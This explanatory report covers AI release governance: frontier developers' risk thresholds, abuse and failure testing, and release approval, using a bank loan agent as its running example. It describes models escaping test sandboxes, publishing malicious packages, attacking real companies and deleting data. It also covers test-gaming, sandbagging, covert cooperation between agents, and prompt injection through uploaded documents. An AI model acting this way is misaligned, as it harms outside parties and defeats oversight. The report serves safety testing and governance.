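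These tiers largely repeat the High and Critical levels in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI (2026) still treats as the foundation of its approach. But the older framework is meant to prevent thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer one, which OpenAI wrote to meet Californian and EU rules, covers single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A model might contribute to a disaster of that smaller size well before it reaches a level that OpenAI first defined with the larger one in mind.

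OpenAI begins with automated tests and decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. If a model scores lower, the company's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, may conclude that it has not reached the threshold. If it scores higher, the group can ask for more evidence, such as attacks by expert testers or studies by outsiders. OpenAI makes the final determination through "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The preset score therefore helps the group decide whether to seek more evidence, but does not settle the outcome by itself.

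The tests measure proxies for danger, such as the ability to answer questions about laboratory work, so a high score doesn't prove that a novice could make a weapon with the model's help. A low score may also understate what a model can do, because users often find ways to get more out of it after its release. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's capabilities.

The drawback is that outsiders can't tell whether a judgement followed the scores or overrode them. A forum critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the 2025 framework gives no details of the capability tests. If OpenAI published these scores and each model's results, readers could at least see when the company had departed from the preset scores and ask why.

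OpenAI partly makes up for this by erring toward caution. It has treated some models as having crossed a threshold because it was "unable to rule out" that they had. Similarly, in the loan agent's test, the bank assumes the agent is unacceptable until enough files show otherwise.

The company applied this rule to a model called Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. The company tightened security, paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new controls, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached the Critical level, so waiting for proof would have delayed the stricter controls by 25 days. OpenAI's *Safety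 overview* (2026) accompanied the model's release on 3 September.

The Astra case also showed that OpenAI had not set its standard for Critical safeguards in advance. Under the 2025 framework, the company was to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet such a standard. It had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it was still promising to do so. OpenAI could argue that its new security controls supplied the missing standard, but it was working them out when it already had the model, under the same pressures as a bank that chooses its error limit after the test.

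### Anthropic's move to argued cases

Anthropic has given up some of its preset standards. Its first policy, in 2023, relied on tests specified in advance. In October 2024, it replaced them with an affirmative case, a reasoned argument that a model is far enough from a capability threshold. Anthropic said that predefined tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the real danger justified, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. It also dropped a fixed sixfold buffer between its models and the thresholds, because testing science was too immature to determine how big the buffer should be.

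In February 2026, the company stopped listing the safeguards that future models would need because it had found such lists "overly rigid". It still has capability thresholds, including one for helping people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. If a model crosses this threshold, the company now recommends instead that its developer make a strong argument that small groups will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

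Anthropic admits that one developer's idea of a good argument may differ greatly from another's. It would prefer to have third parties, eventually including governments, judge the arguments of all the leading developers.

Until then, each company largely judges its own case. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critique of the February version, that a company can always convince itself if the release matters enough. He writes that the old levels constrained Anthropic because it had to take the expensive step or admit that it hadn't. He also asks whether people who trust Anthropic to judge its own case would trust OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI to do the same. He concedes that a government with a veto over releases might abuse it.

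Mowshowitz also complains that the policy has no gate before release. The current version does make a senior official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for approving relevant releases, but it sets no standard in advance that would force the officer to refuse.

A preset standard can also distort judgement. If crossing a line would oblige a company to stop training for a year, its staff have a strong reason to decide that the model hasn't crossed it. They can be franker when nothing follows automatically from their answer. But a frank report on a dangerous model protects people only if someone acts on it, and an argued case lets the company decide whether to act.

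Anthropic has also kept changing its thresholds. It revised the one for automated AI research in April and July 2026 and the one for new biological and chemical weapons in May. In one of the July changes, Anthropic decided that the research threshold would not count as crossed if AI progress were steady but would be far slower without AI's help, because the trend might continue instead of speeding up. That argument is reasonable, but the company resolved an ambiguity in the direction that triggers fewer duties, in the same month as the models that METR thought might plausibly have crossed an early warning threshold.

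### Weighing what rivals do

Both companies also let their standards depend on their competitors. The reasoning is based on marginal risk, the risk a system adds beyond what other available systems pose. If attackers can already get the same help from a rival's model, one company's extra safeguards may prevent little harm.

Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may lower its required safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must first judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger.

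Under Anthropic's rules, if the company concludes that the industry's total risk is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, its risk report must compare its models and safeguards with competitors'. The report must also describe the benefits of continuing and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve risk reports, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve a report when marginal risk plays a major role in the decision.

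Some of Anthropic's promises also depend on where its competitors stand. It will delay development as needed if it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will match or exceed their efforts, again delaying if necessary. Mowshowitz points out that neither promise covers what he considers the most likely situation, a close race against a competitor with weaker safeguards. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but doesn't commit to it.

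Marginal risk is a sound basis for some decisions. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. A bank reasons similarly when it compares the loan agent with the officers it would replace. It can build that comparison into a fixed threshold, such as "no more wrong refusals than the officers make on the same files".

This reasoning fails when every laboratory uses it. Suppose five laboratories offer similar models that together create a 5% chance of a catastrophe each year. If one withdrew its model, most attackers would switch to the other four, and the risk might fall to 4.8%. Each laboratory can therefore truthfully say that it adds only 0.2 percentage points. Those five shares add up to one percentage point, so no laboratory takes responsibility for the remaining four percentage points of risk.

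OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival is also weaker than it sounds. If OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests and the rival's block 80%, OpenAI could drop to 85% and keep its promise, while letting through fifteen times as many dangerous requests as before. Its condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition. Anthropic's rule that the board and the Trust must agree is a better safeguard, because it involves people other than the executives who proposed going ahead.

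### When a threshold may move

Anthropic is right that tests go out of date. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, so the test could no longer distinguish it from a stronger model. OpenAI also worried that Astra's training data included some of the test material, and built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. A rule allowing only the original test to count would have made the assessment worse.

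OpenAI changed the test but kept the same written definition of the Critical level, which is far safer than redefining the level itself. A laboratory can also add levels instead of dropping preset ones. Google DeepMind (2025) added a further set of capability levels in some areas in an April 2026 update to its announcement.

Some thresholds will still turn out wrong. The loan agent's limit might prove unreachable, or the bank might discover that a wrong refusal does more harm than it thought. A new threshold should normally apply only to versions that nobody has tested yet. If the bank can't wait, someone outside the engineering team should approve the change, and the test report should compare the result with both the old and new limits. The approver can then see, for example, that a version failed the old limit of 1 in 1,000 but passed the new limit of 1 in 500.

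Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's governance framework rules out changing a threshold while a model is awaiting assessment. Anthropic publishes its changes by the day a new version takes effect. OpenAI allows itself 30 days to publish changes to its governance framework, which is long enough to release a model under a standard the public hasn't seen.

Developers would have much less reason to weigh their rivals' conduct if a limit applied to all of them. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed such limits, with perplexity as a shared metric. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. A week after his proposal,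 OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* put forward a starting point for shared safety standards.

An inspector could measure perplexity without judging anyone's argument, provided all developers used the same text and split it into tokens the same way. But perplexity tracks general ability better than any particular danger. Later training can make a model much better at hacking without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so developers would still need separate thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons.

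## Abuse testing and failure testing

Suppose the loan agent passes its test, handling 3,500 random files from the past year without a wrong refusal. The bank now knows how the agent treats ordinary applications under normal conditions, but not how it would treat a bank statement written to mislead it. Last year's applicants were dealing with loan officers, so they had no reason to hide instructions to a machine in their documents. The bank also doesn't know what happens when the service that confirms applicants' incomes goes down, because the service was running during the test.

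Abuse testing would cover the misleading statement, and failure testing would cover the broken service. They need different methods because an attacker searches for the worst case, while accidents depend on the conditions in which the system is used.

If one in a million of the documents people might upload would trick the agent into lending to someone it should refuse, a random test on 3,000 files has about a 0.3% chance of including one. But an attacker can keep adjusting a document based on the agent's responses, perhaps find a version that works in an afternoon, and then sell it to 500 people. How often such a document would turn up by chance therefore hardly matters, and abuse testers instead measure how much effort an attack takes and what the attacker gains from it.

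Blurred scans, outages and month-end rushes happen at rates that depend on the applicants, the equipment and the calendar, and nobody directs them at the agent's weak spots. The bank can list these conditions, estimate how often each occurs, and recreate them.

### Abuse testing, step by step

Testers start by listing who would gain from misusing the system, because without a list they tend to try the attacks they find technically interesting. They then turn each entry into an abuse case, a short statement of who does what and which result counts as success.

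| Who gains | Abuse case | The attack succeeds if | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An applicant with too little income | Hides instructions to the agent in an uploaded bank statement | The agent accepts an application that the rules refuse | Many people copy the trick |
| A broker paid per loan | Resubmits a refused application with small changes | A later version passes, though the applicant's finances are the same | Borrowers take on debts they can't repay |
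| A criminal with a stolen identity | Sends forged payslips in the victim's name | The agent accepts documents that a loan officer would question | The victim gets the bill |
| A violent former partner | Writes to the agent posing as the applicant | The agent reveals the applicant's address | Someone gets hurt |
| A dishonest employee | Adds a line to the agent's instructions that favours friends | The altered version decides real cases | The fraud continues for months |

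The bank then decides how much time and access the testers get. It could give them only the access an applicant has, but they may have two weeks to find flaws that real attackers have years to look for. To compensate, the bank can show the testers the agent's instructions and filters and give them a private copy to attack as often as they like. If testers with little access find nothing, that is only weak evidence that the agent is safe. The agent's builders should not do the testing, because they would have to attack their own work.

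When an attack fails, testers should also be able to see what the agent did, change the attack and try again, as a real attacker would.

For each successful attack, the testers record the harm, the skill and money required, and how often the attack works. Even an attack that works only one time in 50 gives an applicant who can upload 50 documents a 64% chance of at least one success. If the bank allows only three uploads, the chance falls to 6%.

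The engineers then fix the fault, and the safer way is to limit what a misled agent can do. Blocking the tester's exact wording is quicker, but it won't stop an attacker who words the instructions differently. The bank could instead have the agent only copy figures from documents, and have an ordinary program apply the lending rules. Hidden instructions might still make the agent copy a false income, but they could no longer make it accept the application, and the bank could check the income against the employer's payroll records.

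Finally, the testers repeat the original attacks and try new versions of them. They also rerun the ordinary accuracy test, because a fix can hurt honest applicants. A filter that rejects any document with unexpected text might reject a payslip because the employer printed a holiday notice on it.

### What attackers have achieved

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest in which almost 2,000 people competed to make AI agents break their own rules. The security company Gray Swan ran it on its online platform in March and April 2025. The contest covered 22 models in 44 realistic scenarios and used simulated tools to prevent real harm. Entrants saw immediately whether an attack had worked and competed for $171,800 in prizes. Automated judges scored the attacks, and government experts could settle appeals.

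The entrants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly. Attacks hidden in data that the agent read, such as a document or web page, succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent. When the goal was to make the agent take a forbidden action, the rates were 36.8% for hidden attacks and 4.2% for direct ones. The rates for hidden attacks are more relevant to the loan agent because it routinely reads documents from strangers.

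The organisers then replayed some of the best attacks against 19 models. Most of the models broke their rules in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 attempts. Because these attacks had already worked at least once, the replay measured how well they transferred between models, not how hard they were to invent.

The models in the contest are now old. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that in November 2026, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of succeeding against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance against Gemini 4 Neon. These tests use forbidden requests rather than hidden instructions, so the figures can't be compared directly with the contest's. At 1.4%, someone who made 50 independent attempts would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once.

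A defence can look far stronger than it is if testers use only a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which originally had reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work and adapted it using automated search and human attackers. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Against two of them, a standard set of fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time.

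Nasr and colleagues assumed that attackers have plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it would be. Few people applying for a consumer loan would use that much computing power themselves, but they could buy a finished attack from someone who had. The defences were also tested on different tasks, so the results don't show which one is best.

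*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) compares an attacker who uses one fixed attack with an attacker who gets up to ten rounds to refine it against each defence. A bank can run both tests on a modest budget. If fixed attacks on its loan agent succeed 1% of the time and adapted ones succeed 60% of the time, the bank should plan for 60%.

Some systems have become much harder to attack. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) covers models released up to October 2025 and compares AISI's tests of the safeguards on two leading models released six months apart. On the earlier model, experts needed ten minutes to find an attack that worked across a range of requests for help with biological weapons. On the later one, they needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new attack. But AISI has found similarly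 broad attacks on every system it has tested, and biological misuse is among the best-defended areas. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated way to create such attacks against the best-defended systems, so the time experts needed may now overstate how well the safeguards protect.

A more capable model is not necessarily safer. Using data from the Gray Swan contest, AISI found that differences in capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. The effort the developer had put into defences mattered most.

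The research organisation FAR.AI measures an attacker's costs in dollars. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) describes how FAR.AI tried, under identical conditions, to get four leading models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, but breaking those of either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. The bank could use the same measure for the loan agent. An attack that costs $300 to develop is profitable for someone who obtains a $15,000 loan and doesn't plan to repay it.

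### Ranking possible failures

Failure testing also starts with a list of possible failures, which engineers often draw up using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). A team notes how each part of the system could fail, what would happen next, and how anyone would notice. The US military introduced FMEA in the late 1940s, and carmakers later adopted it widely.

The team then rates each failure from 1 to 10 on severity (how bad the effect would be), occurrence (how often the failure is likely to happen) and detection (how likely it is to escape notice). A detection rating of 10 means that existing checks would almost certainly miss the failure. The team multiplies the three ratings to get a score from 1 to 1,000 and deals with the highest-scoring failures first.

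| Failure of the loan agent | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It misreads the income on a blurred scan | 6 | 6 | 5 | 180 |
| The income service is down, and the agent treats no answer as no income | 7 | 3 | 8 | 168 |
| It puts one applicant's details in another applicant's letter | 9 | 2 | 6 | 108 |
| Its letters go out a day late at the end of the month | 3 | 9 | 4 | 108 |

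By these scores, leaking someone's finances to a stranger is no more urgent than sending a letter a day late. The scores mislead because the ratings are ranks, which show order but not the size of the differences. For example, an occurrence rating of 2 might mean one case in 100,000, and a rating of 4 might mean one in 1,000. Moving from 2 to 4 doubles the score, although the failure is a hundred times more common.

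In 2019, US and German car industry bodies replaced the multiplied score in their joint handbook with tables that put severity first. The bank can similarly test every failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its other ratings.

Multiplication is valid with real quantities. Suppose 5% of the 200,000 applicants each year upload poor scans, the agent wrongly refuses 2% of those applicants, and staff catch half of the mistakes. That leaves 100 wrong refusals a year, which cost the applicants about $270,000 in extra interest. The bank can compare this figure with the price of a better scanner app. The list is useful even without numbers, because writing it makes someone consider what the agent does when the income service does not respond.

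### Breaking parts on purpose

Testers can use fault injection, which means deliberately causing a failure and watching what the system does. In a copy of the bank's system, they switch off the income service, slow it down, or have it return yesterday's records. They also give the agent a blank page, a payslip in another currency, and a file that mixes two people's documents.

The testers should write down the correct response before each test. For example, if the income service is down, the agent should pass the case to a loan officer, not refuse it. FINOS's *System Acceptance Testing*, guidance from an open-source group for the finance industry, recommends agreeing in advance how a system should behave under stress, with invalid inputs and in failure scenarios. It also suggests checking whether an answer contains the right information instead of looking for an exact match, because a language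 model rarely words an answer the same way twice.

FINOS also says that a pass rate below 100% is likely to be acceptable for systems built on language models. That is sensible for the test set as a whole, but an overall rate can hide a serious fault. If the agent passes 95 of 100 tests but fails all five tests run with the income service down, it will probably mishandle every case during the next outage.

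Faults can also occur together. Twelve faults make 66 pairs, too many to test thoroughly, so testers can choose pairs that share a cause. For instance, a network problem might bring down the income service and delay uploads at the same time.

Some firms inject faults into live systems. For more than a decade, Netflix has used a program that shuts down its servers at random, usually during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. A paused film does little harm, but the loan agent could refuse real applicants during such a test, so the bank should experiment only on a copy of the system.

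### Trial runs and drills

A copy of the system can't reproduce everything that real applicants do. In a shadow run, the agent receives each new application and makes a decision, but the bank acts only on the loan officer's decision. The bank gets about 800 applications each working day, so a four-week run covers about 16,000. Staff can then examine the cases where the agent and the officer disagree.

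A shadow run shows how the agent handles real scans, Monday-morning peaks and the current mix of employers. A run in June will miss the Christmas workers who apply in January. A shadow run also can't show how people will react to the agent, because nobody has yet received one of its decisions or learned how to get around it. The bank must cut the agent off from the systems that send letters and pay out loans, or the trial could affect real applicants.

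The bank should also practise working without the agent. A loan officer handles about eight cases a day, so replacing the agent would take 100 officers. If the bank has kept only 20, they can decide 160 cases a day, and the backlog grows by 640 a day. After a five-day week, 3,200 people are waiting. A drill in which the bank turns off the agent for one morning would reveal the shortage, along with smaller problems such as expired passwords.

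Rollback, or returning to an earlier version, needs practice too. During Knight Capital's 45 minutes of runaway trading, its staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which made things worse because the old function then started on those servers as well. A rehearsal on a copy of the system would probably have exposed the danger. At the bank, the drill should include finding the applicants whom the faulty version refused, because restoring the old version doesn't reopen their cases.

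### Being right every time

An agent that answers a question correctly once may get it wrong the next time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, and those in each family need the same skill but differ in details such as names, order or layout. The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times.

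The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. A second measure was the estimated chance that a model would answer every question in a family of four correctly four times in a row. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% on single tries, 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra, but only 63.0% on whole families, 29.4 points behind.

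The family measure is strict. One wrong answer in a family's 24 runs reduces the model's score for that family to a third, because only a third of the possible sets of four runs exclude the mistake.

GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time and got 16 answers in a row right 92.4% of the time. If its errors were spread evenly at random, the second figure would be only 70%. It was higher because the model tended to fail the same few questions every time. Across all the models, about half of the lost score came from questions a model never got right, and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

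Running a file five times, as the challengers did, can reveal answers that change from run to run, but it can't reveal a mistake that the loan agent makes only with a slightly different file. Kelly and colleagues found that a model that failed one question in a family usually got the other three right every time. The bank should therefore also change the employer's name, the order of the pages and the payslip's layout, and check that the decision stays the same.

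Misreading images caused 73% of the wrong answers. This is a bad sign for an agent that works from scanned documents, and more reasoning effort may not help much. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its family score by 42.4 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3.1 points on visual ones.

The study includes only questions that at least one model had already failed, so error rates on everyday work should be lower. People got 90.8% right when tested on one question from each family. They weren't asked to answer repeatedly or try the variants, so the study can't show whether a loan officer would be more consistent than the agent.

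### Forecasting rare behaviour

A model may give a dangerous answer so rarely that no test of practical size would catch it, yet give it regularly once millions of people use the model. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to estimate this risk from a small test.

The researchers start by treating each question as having its own chance of producing a bad answer. A model might refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times in 10,000 and answer it once. An ordinary test would almost certainly record a refusal, so it would not distinguish this request from one the model never answers. The researchers measure this chance either by asking the same question many times or by using the probabilities the model assigns to its possible words.

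The researchers then look at the riskiest questions. The more questions people ask, the riskier the worst of them is likely to be, and they found that this risk grows in a regular way. In the invented example below, the developer has measured the first two rows and forecasts the others.

| Number of questions | Chance of a bad answer to the riskiest one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
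| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |

One in a million is 10⁻⁶ and one in 10,000 is 10⁻⁴, so the exponent shrank by a third, from 6 to 4, when the number of questions grew tenfold. If the pattern holds, it shrinks by a third again to about 2.7, and then to about 1.8. In general, if *p* is the chance for the riskiest of *n* questions, then:

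−log *p* = *C* × *n*⁻ᵏ

Here *C* and *k* are constants that depend on the model and the type of question. Taking logarithms again turns this curve into a straight line. The researchers fit the line to the ten riskiest questions in the test and extend it to the number of questions they expect in real use.

One test of this method used requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When 900 questions were used to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes and models, 72% were that close. The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is the more dangerous mistake because it makes a model look safer than it is.

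Small risks also add up, even when no single question stands out as risky. If each of the loan agent's 200,000 cases a year has a one-in-a-million chance of exposing someone's personal details, the chance of at least one exposure that year is about 18%.

The bank could try the method by running 1,000 files 100 times each and forecasting the worst of a year's 200,000 applications. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for up to a thousand times as many questions as in the original test, so this 200-fold increase is within that range. The bank would have to run the riskiest files more than 100 times each, because a file that fails once in 1,000 runs will usually show no failures in 100.

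The method assumes that future questions resemble those in the test. This is reasonable for blurred scans, but not for a broker who studies each refusal and adjusts the next application. The study did not cover attackers who adapt, so a low forecast does not justify skipping abuse testing.

### When a model recognises a test

All these methods assume that a system behaves the same in tests as in real use. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so developers could miss dangerous abilities before release. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its tests of cyber capabilities.

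A model might also hide its abilities by deliberately doing badly on tests. AISI confirmed that models can do this when told to. It also searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for models that did it unprompted. It found none that reasoned openly about underperforming, though in a few cases a model noticed the test and acted differently. The search relied on the models' written reasoning, so it could have missed deliberate underperformance that the reasoning didn't mention.

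Knowing it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise that a model could solve only by attacking a system outside the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The newer models acted this way only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic can't be sure whether they would do the same to a real system.

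The loan agent could pick up on simpler clues that it is being tested, such as an applicant called Test Person 7 or an employer that doesn't exist. Testers can run the same files with and without such clues and compare the error rates. If the rates differ, the bank should rely on the result from the more realistic files. It can also compare the test results with those of a shadow run on real applications.

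### When a test does harm

The more realistic a test is, the more damage it can do if something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts that the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had first broken out of an isolated test environment. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the agents had been communicating and working together beforehand.

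After the attack, OpenAI paused research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later restarted them one by one, with stronger barriers between the models and the internet. It also paused one stage of training on its newest models for two weeks. Its monitoring had not covered every run with tools, so it expanded that too. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

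Anthropic searched its records and found that its models had also entered real outside systems. By September, it had identified four incidents, all in exercises built by the same outside partner. In each exercise, a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a piece of secret text. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public source of most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. A research model broke into other people's accounts but stopped when it realised they were real. In reruns from earlier points in that incident, it usually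 carried on.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later concluded that it had trusted these statements too much. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and to a habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way let the model continue. Its testing before release had not revealed how serious this was, and had never included an exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real and had no permitted solution.

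In another incident, AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a cyber test, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that agents then went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. By October, it had tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran, and reviewed their design, and it was ready to resume most of its testing.

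Monitoring helps only if a model's explanations can't prevent the monitor from raising an alarm. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors, which checks a model's written reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that the setting was simulated. Another new monitor, which blocks actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour in tests. A simple alarm triggered whenever a test system contacts an outside address would not depend on the model's explanation.

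A test of the loan agent could also do more ordinary harm, such as sending refusal letters to real people or running credit checks that stay on their records. Testers should disconnect the mail system even if they tell the agent that the letters are fake. Before each test, someone outside the team that built the test environment should try to send a letter and reach an outside website from inside it, and the test should start only if both attempts fail. The copy of the agent being tested should have no passwords for live systems, and a named person with the authority to stop the test should watch it.

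## Formal release approval: who decides, on what evidence

Suppose the loan agent has passed its accuracy test, but at 95% confidence the result allows for up to about 170 wrong refusals a year. Two weeks of attacks with hidden instructions changed none of the agent's decisions, but the abuse testers got two of 50 forged payslips past it, and one reviewer wants to wait until spring. A pass mark can't settle whether to release the agent, because nobody set one for forged payslips or for the reviewer's doubts.

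A single named person should decide whether faster answers for applicants justify the remaining harm, because when a committee of nine approves a release, each member can assume that another one read the evidence.

The risk that the approver accepts falls mostly on other people, such as the applicants whom the agent will wrongly refuse, and they have no say in the decision. A good approver therefore writes down who could be hurt, how badly, and why the release is still worth it, in terms the bank could show to one of those applicants.

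### From evidence to signature

The first step is for a validator to assemble an evidence file, because engineers who want a release will tend to put the good results first. The file contains the agent's purpose, the thresholds and the dates the bank set them, every test result, including failed attempts, and the challengers' open findings with the builders' answers.

The file should also list what nobody tested. Similarly, the safeguards reports OpenAI compiles under its Preparedness Framework state any notable limits of their information. Each report also matches the ways a model could cause severe harm to the safeguards against them, with evidence of how well the safeguards work and an estimate of the residual risk.

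Next, the reviewers recommend releasing the agent, releasing it under stated conditions, or holding it back. "No objection" is not a recommendation, because reviewers can write it without deciding whether the agent is safe enough.

A reviewer who disagrees with the others adds a dissent in their own words, and the approver answers it in writing. Without the dissent, a report that four people support and one opposes can reach the approver as "the team recommends release". The bank can also review past dissents, and if four out of ten predicted a real problem, it should give the next one more weight.

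The approver then decides yes, no, or yes with conditions. Conditional approval is tempting because it pleases everyone, but the conditions are easy to forget, as JPMorgan's were in the London Whale case. Each condition therefore needs an owner, a deadline, and a consequence if nobody meets it. An approver who has signed sixty releases without refusing or changing one is probably not making decisions.

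The approver signs for one version and one purpose. The live servers already reject any version whose hash lacks a valid signature, but this check doesn't prevent anyone from using an approved version for an unapproved purpose. The software that sends applications to the agent should therefore check the purpose too. It could reject applications for company loans, send excluded applicants to a loan officer, and stop sending the agent applications on the day the approval expires.

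### The loan agent's approval record

The release decision should fit on one page, even if the evidence file runs to hundreds. The names and figures in this record are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Loan agent 14, hash ending 7c41e9 |
| Purpose | Applying the bank's lending rules to consumer loan applications |
| Excluded uses | Company loans, setting interest rates |
| Expected benefit | Answers in minutes instead of two weeks |
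| Test results | No wrong refusals in 3,500 random files (limit: 1 in 1,000) or in 598 files from each of five groups (limit: 1 in 200); hidden instructions changed no decisions; 2 of 50 forged payslips got through |
| Gap in the tests | Few files from seasonal workers, who mostly apply in January |
| Residual risk | Up to about 170 wrong refusals a year, costing applicants about $460,000 in extra interest; some loans to fraudsters |
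| Recommendation | Validation specialist: release under conditions 1 and 2 |
| Dissent | Former loan officer: wait until March, because seasonal workers' payslips are unusual and the agent may misread them |
| Answer to the dissent | The concern is sound, but condition 3 deals with it without making everyone else wait |
| Decision | Yes, with conditions |
| Condition 1 | Loan officers decide any case in which the employer can't confirm the income (owner: head of lending; agent stops if breached) |
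| Condition 2 | The bank keeps at least 50 loan officers, who can decide half the daily cases if the agent fails (owner: head of operations; agent's share of cases falls if breached) |
| Condition 3 | Loan officers decide seasonal workers' cases until the agent passes a test on 598 of them (owner: head of validation; no deadline, because the exclusion stays until then) |
| Approval ends | After 12 months, or sooner if weekly rechecks find four wrong refusals in a month |
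| Approver | Helen Marsh, chief risk officer, with signature and date |

The former loan officer's dissent improved the decision even though the approver didn't follow it. Without that paragraph, the agent would have decided thousands of seasonal workers' applications in January on almost no evidence.

Helen Marsh is a better approver than the head of lending, who gains from a quick release, or the validation specialist, who would be approving their own work. But a risk officer can be too cautious, because people blame approvers for releases that go wrong and rarely for delays. The record therefore includes the expected benefit of the release, to show what would be lost by waiting.

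### Who decides at OpenAI and Anthropic

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's dangerous abilities and the residual risk, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee accepts the residual risk and decides whether to release the model. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board may reverse it.

The advisory group can't block a release. The framework lets the company's leadership decide without it, so that the group can't "filibuster". The leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes the group's final decisions. A member who opposes a release that the leadership wants therefore relies on that same leadership for reappointment. OpenAI says it keeps the terms short to bring in fresh perspectives while allowing some members to stay on.

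Employees can request a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation on capability levels, with limits for very sensitive information. This makes it harder for the leadership to overrule the group quietly. The board's power to reverse a decision is useful when a model runs on OpenAI's own servers, because the company can switch it off. Once a company has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone may have a copy, so reversing the decision no longer withdraws the model.

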